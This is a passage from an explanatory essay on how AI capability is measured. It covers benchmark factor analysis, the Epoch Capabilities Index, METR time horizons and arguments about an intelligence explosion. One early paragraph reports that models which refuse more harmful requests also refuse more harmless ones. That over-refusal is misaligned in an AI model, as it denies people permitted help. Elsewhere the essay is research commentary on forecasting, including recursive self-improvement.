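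Missing data can hide other dimensions. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The first component, which explains 79 per cent of the variance, therefore describes how models differ on text.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On eight safety benchmarks, a single factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variance among 134 models, and it took three factors to fit the data well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests correlated negatively with some of the others. Because these benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, a forecaster could reasonably leave them out of a measure of intelligence. But the results show that tests given to a varied set of models don't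 always correlate positively.

### One factor or several?

Studies of AI models disagree about the number of factors partly because they use different rules for when to stop adding them. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Zhu cites a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Under the stricter rule that Zhu chose in advance, the data supported only one.

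This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. A benchmark labelled "mathematical reasoning" should correlate more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with tests of history or law. If it doesn't, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, even though the models can solve mathematical problems.

Zhu applied two tests of construct validity to four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as writing reports or using software. On the first test, these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. For the second, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. Using three factors improved prediction with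 the methods that worked best but worsened it with the others.

A single number therefore predicts most of a model's performance on a new text benchmark, and a profile of separate scores adds a little. The profile matters more to someone choosing between models released in the same month, because those models differ less in overall level. For this reason, Zhu recommends publishing the separate scores.

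Hardy and colleagues favour a structure with one general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers better than a single factor did, but only slightly better than a structure with no general factor, in which each benchmark measures a separate ability. A model's results on one benchmark are already a good guide to its other answers on that benchmark, so this kind of prediction is a weak test of whether a general factor exists.

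### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac asked whether the general factor in AI models should be called intelligence. Psychologists use "achievement" for what someone has learned, as measured by a school exam, and usually reserve "intelligence" for something broader that includes solving unfamiliar problems. In Krakauer's summary, they argue that the factor in language models resembles crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge, and report little evidence of fluid reasoning. They therefore suggested the name "artificial general achievement".

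This fits how developers made the models in that sample. Training a larger model on more text improves its performance in history, law and programming together, much as extra years of school improve a pupil's results in many subjects. It also fits Chollet's distinction between skill and how efficiently a system acquires skills. But the argument is about models available by early 2024. Later models do much better on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which weakens the case for calling the factor mere achievement.

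Haznitrama and colleagues found some evidence that fluid reasoning is partly separate from the general factor. They gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a standard human test that involves working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but at only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few models, only six of which had ARC scores.

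Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. On the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on superficially unrelated tasks. On the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories both fit the correlations between people's scores on different tests.

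The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the deep one is right, improving a model's mathematics should also improve its legal reasoning. If the contingent one is right, developers have to invest in each improvement separately, and overall progress depends on continued investment. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. However, early language models surpassed specialised programs on many language tasks after learning only to predict ordinary web text, which supports the deep explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right. A good test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, but nobody outside the companies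 knows enough about their training data to be sure of finding one.

### Scoring AI on ten human abilities

A different approach starts with a list of human abilities and checks which of them an AI system has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, and weights them equally.

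| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 at all ten abilities and better at seven, so it would rank higher under any reasonable weights. The size of its lead depends on the weights. The lead is 30 points if all ten count equally, 70 if only on-the-spot reasoning counts, and zero if only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory count.

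Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score could mislead. An AI with a score of 90 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by relying on a strength. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work before each task. They consider this inefficient and doubt that it will work for tasks lasting weeks. Still, someone who only wants to know what an AI system can do should test it with such aids, just as one would test Otto with his notebook.

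Factor analysis also misses abilities that all the tested systems lack. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so this ability would contribute nothing to a general factor, even though Hendrycks and colleagues consider its absence perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. Neither model is current, and the researchers' project website gives no scores for newer ones.

Kearns objects to applying a human taxonomy to AI at all. People and language models are different kinds of cognitive system (people, for instance, have no equivalent of a parameter count that predicts their scores), so a category that makes sense for one may not make sense for the other. Ilić and Gignac's results support this objection. They tried to sort their twelve tests into Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They got one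 by using a general factor and a single other factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

The objection is strong if the ten abilities are meant to describe how an AI system works inside, but much weaker if they are a checklist of things people can do. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace a person needs to test it on what that person does, even if the machine's scores don't fall into the same categories.

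The checklist has two gaps. First, it stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that proves a famous theorem gets the same 10 for mathematics as one that can do calculus exercises. The score can show that an AI has reached the human level but not how far it has exceeded it. Second, the human categories come from tests that psychologists designed to measure differences between people, and such tests tend to leave out skills that nearly everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill this gap by adding simple tasks, such as counting the people in a picture.

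### Famous theorems and simple pictures

Recent advances in AI include computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also include a reported formalisation in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts results like these with the simple mistakes leading models still make. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models got it wrong.

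The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three close variants, such as the same task with different names or a different layout. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had answered the original correctly. They then tested 18 models without tools. For each model, they estimated how often it would answer a question correctly in a single attempt, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each question in a group four times.

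| Model | Single attempt | All 16 answers right | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Scores are bound to fall somewhat from the first column to the second, since one mistake in 16 answers is enough to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. So allowing it four attempts instead of one raises its chance of getting a question right at least once only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a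 model never answers correctly, and half from questions that it answers correctly only some of the time.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on the exam, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed. This makes the questions a biased sample of simple tasks, so we can't infer from the results how often models fail at such tasks in general.

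The exam does show that people and models are weak in different areas. On the questions first considered, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and worst on mathematics and symbols, at 76 per cent. The models had the opposite order on the final questions, with 98 per cent for mathematics and symbols and 83 per cent for vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer reliably, also shows consistent weaknesses in current models.

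Extra reasoning does little to correct these mistakes, because a model that has misperceived a picture can't get the right count by reasoning about it. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbols but by only 3 on vision.

Haznitrama and colleagues had already given older models the same kinds of test in words and in pictures, and found signs of a weakness with pictures. On a hard test of keeping track of which boxes have held a token, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description. The description contained no new information about the boxes, so the difficulty was in reading the picture. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, scoring about 81 per cent, compared with 44 per cent with strings of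 symbols, although only nine people took the symbolic version.

Despite these uneven profiles, the models have a clear overall ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all four of the exam's broad categories, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last in three of them. But the gap between two models varies by subject. Claude Fable 5.2 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 15 points on mathematics and symbols and by 28 on vision. Vision was already a relative weakness of Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis.

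Ranking models against people is much harder to justify. An AI system that can prove new theorems but miscounts mugs is better than a typical person at one task and worse at another. As with Chloe and Ana, which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets.

The contrast between proving theorems and counting mugs also partly reflects how people use the answers. A model needs to find a valid proof only once, because a proof-checking program can easily reject thousands of failed attempts. No such program can check how many mugs in a new photograph have steam rising from them, so a user who relies on the model's answer has to accept its error rate. The same error rate can therefore be almost harmless in mathematics but a serious limitation in a job where nobody checks the results.

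## Do AI capability scales measure amounts or only rank order?

A single number can rank AI models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Forecasts of exponential growth depend on those distances, because they compare one year's gain with the next. Suppose the leading model scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years, and someone then rescales the scores in two ways.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
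|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ten to the power of the score | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90, 900, 9,000 |
| Logarithm of the score (base 10) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.18, 0.12 |

The models are in the same order in every row, but progress looks steady in the first, explosive in the second and increasingly slow in the third.

Chalmers accepts that rescaling can make his argument for an intelligence explosion fail, and the table shows how. In the argument, each machine in a chain designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is the size of the first step, the machines in the top row meet the condition. On the logarithmic scale, the first step is 0.30 and every later step is smaller, so the same machines don't meet the condition.

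### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI, into one scale. Models that have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one provide the link between the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

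score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

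When α is 1, the curve gives these scores:

| C − D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A model that scores 88 per cent is therefore 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below it. The first model is 3 units more capable than the second.

The index's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later changed the scale, and GPT-5 now scores 150. Neither version can show that one model is twice as capable as another, but the index could in principle measure differences, as Celsius does for temperature.

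Whether the scale's units are equal depends on the curve used to relate capability to benchmark scores. In the table, going from 27 to 50 per cent and going from 88 to 95 per cent both count as one unit. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first improvement would be more than three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to follow one as computing power increases. They also tried a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the data about equally well.

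*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay about scales of this kind, discusses that comparison. Its author thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, and is more concerned that the index uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

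The assumption matters because benchmark designers respond to the models they test. If each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements will produce large jumps in score even if progress is slowing. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it can only separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks if all the curves have the same shape. The essay reports a rerun of Epoch AI's code in which benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

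Chalmers's requirement that a measure agree with intuition doesn't settle the question either. In a passage the essay quotes, Ho and colleagues report that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but to many users the later gap seemed smaller. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made their estimates for early models unreliable. Without an independent measure of capability, it's hard to know whether the index or the intuition is wrong.

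### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time. For a task that takes a person time t and a model with horizon h,

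chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

This is the index's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. If a model has a four-hour horizon, α is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the model will complete 50 per cent of four-hour tasks, 73 per cent of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. The 50 per cent success rate also averages over tasks with very different results. Of the tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

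*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of about five hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR by then had few tasks hard enough to test the best models, and that the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months.

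METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

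Hours have a true zero, so a ten-hour horizon is twice a five-hour one, but each doubling is not necessarily an equally large improvement in the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

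### One picture on two axes

Plotted against time, the index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons shoot upwards. The essay's author argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert one into the other supports this:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of C a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, so a gap of 1.05 units in C corresponds to a 48-fold increase in the horizon. Similarly, in METR's own data, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 per cent of tasks it completes.

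The essay suggests that the curve may be exponential because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might solve in an afternoon a problem that would take someone else weeks with the textbooks, but we would hesitate to call the student dozens of times better at mathematics. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. If human time grows this way, steady improvement in a model will produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

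The essay compares two versions of Claude. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. The author admits that the example may be unfair, because the estimates are very uncertain and the gain at 80 per cent reliability was only about 40 per cent of the earlier total. But anything that grows by doubling adds as much in its latest doubling as in its whole previous history, so anyone who treats the time horizon as an amount of intelligence has to accept a similar conclusion every few months.

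I think this is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as an amount of intelligence, but it doesn't make the index correct. According to the essay, neither scale measures capability itself, and both are like a footballer's sprint times. Speed has a proper scale and helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10 per cent faster isn't 10 per cent better at football. Similarly, the index measures how well models answer benchmark questions, and nobody knows what curve relates that to general ability. Early thermometers had a comparable problem. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands evenly as it warms, so temperature scales based on the two liquids disagree. Scientists eventually found a theory of temperature that let them correct each instrument. They also had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and AI has few equivalents.

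Claims that AI progress is speeding up depend on the scale used. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when AI research makes overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If horizons double every four months and we measure progress in hours, the rate of progress also doubles every four months, even though the trend hasn't changed. The threshold only makes sense on a scale where ordinary progress is a straight line, such as the index or the number of doublings.

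METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that part of the evidence is a rough doubling of Anthropic's progress on the index. This is a real doubling only if the index's units stay equal as benchmarks change. An earlier acceleration, in 2024, appears in both the index and the time horizons. The essay's author suggests that both may partly reflect a switch to harder tests that separate models more sharply, but calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024, so the acceleration may well have been real.

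### Units that matter in practice

A defender of time horizons can reply that the metric doesn't need to measure intelligence to be useful. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks human working time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Employers pay for work by the hour, so they care whether a machine can do a day's work or a month's, whatever that implies about intelligence. Forecasts in hours are also easy to check. For example, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

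This defence depends on how closely METR's tasks resemble real jobs. Most of the tasks involve software, and they have clear goals and automatic scoring. The human times are also for people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of a professional's work. The November update included some tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

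Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would only delay a forecast, by about five doublings in OpenAI's case. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem because the two measures then grow at different rates.

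Measuring economic outcomes avoids having to infer performance in jobs from performance on test tasks. The essay calls them the least bad measure, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, and it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter. But money doesn't measure capability. The best footballers are only slightly faster or stronger than typical professionals but earn vastly more, because a small advantage can decide who wins. A useful model can also have little economic effect for years if companies are slow to change how they work. Forecasts of wages or output therefore use units that everyone understands, but they require predicting the behaviour of customers, firms and governments as well as the progress of AI.

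### Bostrom's forecast on other scales

In Bostrom's growth equation, the rate of change of intelligence is the effort put into improving a system divided by its recalcitrance. In his best-known example, people supply a constant effort that would double the system's intelligence every 18 months by itself. The system adds an effort proportional to its own intelligence, starting with as much as the people supply, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises. If intelligence I starts at 1 and t is in months, the equation becomes

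dI/dt = 0.0385 × (1 + I) × I

The factor (1 + I) is the combined effort of the people and the system, and the second I comes from the falling recalcitrance. The solution doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The table shows the solution on three scales.

| Months | 0 | 7.5 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, I | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 25 | infinite |
| Number of doublings, log₂ I | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.7 | infinite |
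| I/(1 + I) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same machine. Taking logarithms turns ordinary exponential growth into a straight line, but it can't remove an infinity. The scale in the last row does remove it, and intelligence on that scale grows exponentially at a modest rate, taking the full 18 months to double from 0.5 to 1.

Even if we rescale intelligence, the machine in Bostrom's forecast overtakes any particular rival on the same date, because overtaking depends only on order. But Bostrom can't work out those dates without his assumptions about effort and recalcitrance, which treat intelligence as an amount. Effort can be proportional to intelligence only on a scale where "twice as intelligent" has a meaning.

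A meaningful scale also lets people check whether a forecast was wrong. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model in which the human population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and we can tell that the forecast failed because people can be counted. Nobody could check in the same way whether a machine's intelligence had doubled in 7.5 months.

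### Transistors and intelligence

Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. On that assumption, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people will find implausible. Thorstad says that anyone who accepts the figure has to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown so much, and why more of it would proportionately increase the ability to design AI or give machines the extraordinary powers that forecasters expect.

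One possible reply is that the figure is large only because the starting point was so low. If the 1972 computer had a billionth of a person's intelligence, a computer 33 million times more intelligent would have only about 3 per cent of a person's intelligence. If the 1972 computer had a millionth, the new one would have as much intelligence as 33 people. We can't use the ratio to compare computers with people until we place the 1972 computer on the same scale as a person.

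Another reply is that each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, much as Altman's rule implies. A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings, so on this view computers have gained 25 equal steps of intelligence since 1972. This is easier to believe, but it makes an intelligence explosion harder to achieve, because another 25 steps would take another 33-million-fold increase in hardware. For intelligence to grow exponentially, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially.

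Thorstad thinks the evidence favours this slower relationship. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. For chess, however, the result depends on the scale. In the Elo rating system, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Computers rose from 800 points in 1956 to 2,700 in 1997, which multiplied their odds against any given opponent by about 56,000. Measured by odds, their progress was exponential, though it fell well short of the ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine.

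In 2024, Thorstad wrote that nobody had yet supplied a plausible metric of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published a year later, grows exponentially and measures something more useful than winning at chess. It partly meets his challenge by showing that performance on an important class of tasks can grow exponentially in a meaningful unit. But it doesn't show that intelligence has grown at the same rate, and a longer horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee power over anything else.

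## Do the arguments for an intelligence explosion and for AI risk need one kind of intelligence?

Chalmers restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about a single premise.

### The proportionality thesis

Call the first machine that is more intelligent than any person AI₁, and call its creator AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). In outline, the argument is:

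1. If anyone builds a machine more intelligent than every person, there will be an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something prevents it.
3. If the series goes on for long enough, it will reach superintelligence.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third depends mainly on the scale. The second relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The phrase "unless something prevents it" covers wars, energy shortages and decisions not to build the next machine.

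The thesis doesn't have to hold for ever. Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. The series then needs 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But gains might shrink. If the first is 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

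and no machine in the series is ever more than 21 per cent above the starting point. The table adds two cases in which gains shrink more slowly. Human intelligence is 1.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 | 107 | No limit |
| 98 per cent as large | 2.4 | 21 | About 130 |
| 95 per cent as large | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
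| Half as large | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An explosion can therefore happen even if returns diminish slightly. In the second row, the series still grows more than a hundredfold, although this takes 144 generations. But the first three rows are hard to tell apart after ten generations, so early gains are weak evidence of where a series will end.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, he suggests, but it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Returns could have been high then and still have fallen later. He cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving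 at the usual rate only because companies put far more money and labour into the work. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra research themselves. The semiconductor figures show that problems get harder, but they can't show whether the machines' research ability would grow faster than the difficulty.

In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks his argument may largely depend on it. He also passed on a parody that a teacher had suggested at one of his talks. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another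 doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and every pupil has a human brain with human limits. Machine designers, unlike teachers, can also change the "brain". Still, the parody shows that skill at producing successors leads to an explosion only if the skill passes to the successors and grows at each step.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that uses two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G amplifies itself, as programming ability would if better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G, such as some kind of scientific reasoning.

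To make this precise, he gives each system x a score G(x), which is a positive number. G′(x) is the highest score of any system that x could create. G amplifies itself if people can create a system that scores higher than they do, and if, for any two systems a and b in the series that follows,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

The proportionality thesis can also be applied to a single testable ability, such as programming. Suppose people score 10 for programming and can build a machine that scores 11. The machine's score is 1.1 times theirs, so under the thesis the best machine it can build must score at least 1.1 times as high as the best they can build. That machine scores at least 12.1, the next at least 13.3, and so on without limit.

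The condition on H is weaker. For any level of H, some level of G must guarantee it. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G gains 10 per cent per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold increase in G. But H could grow far more slowly and still meet the condition. If H starts at 1 and gains one unit each time G rises tenfold, a hundredfold increase in H takes 2,392 generations. Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, but of little use to a forecaster.

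The second version doesn't require anyone to combine a machine's abilities into a total, so it doesn't matter if the machine is bad at music. It also depends less on the choice of scale. If G amplifies itself on one scale and H rises without limit as G does, then H will rise without limit even if someone measures G differently. A forecaster can choose an H with a natural unit, such as the number of effective drugs a system can design in a year.

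But we still have to find out which capacities rise with G. Chalmers lists several that people care about, including the capacities to do science, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. He says that most of them don't amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they were linked to something that does. He adds that abilities that are linked in people may not be linked in machines. Correlations between AI benchmarks help only partly, because they don't show what would happen if a machine improved only its programming.

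Two of Chalmers's observations make the links more plausible. First, they have to hold for only one type of system, as long as that type can keep producing more of its own kind. Second, it is enough for G to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if the machine with G lacks H itself. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, built a machine that beat Kasparov, though they could not have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a machine that is good at programming and bad at chemistry might write an excellent chemistry program, though it would probably also need chemical data and experiments.

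The distinction between G and intelligence also shows a second problem with the Turing example. Thorstad points out that the example concerns design ability, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could reply that design ability is the G he needs. But then the example has to show that a small advantage in design ability produces machines with a large advantage in design ability, and Turing's machines arguably had none. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person small, since the computer is such good evidence that it was large. Thorstad is right about this, and the example doesn't support the idea of a self-amplifying capacity. AI systems that help to develop their successors now exist, and they are a much better source of evidence.

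### Many dimensions

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. His objection applies regardless of how intelligence might grow. He doubts that anyone could rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Zoologists have found striking differences in how animals think, but no single scale for ranking them. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it has other abilities far below ours. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw a branching tree, on which every living species has been evolving for equally long.

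Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power, which are separate skills. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than the essay's author at all of them, and is therefore better at playing centre field. This relation, called dominance, shows that a comparison can make sense without a single dimension.

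The parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* makes the same point about size. A cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would use, even though there is no accepted way to combine height, volume and weight. In a passage quoted in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, the parody gives the mock argument that "human-level largeness" could mean any of these, and people vary in all of them, so any future machine will be larger than people in some ways and smaller in others.

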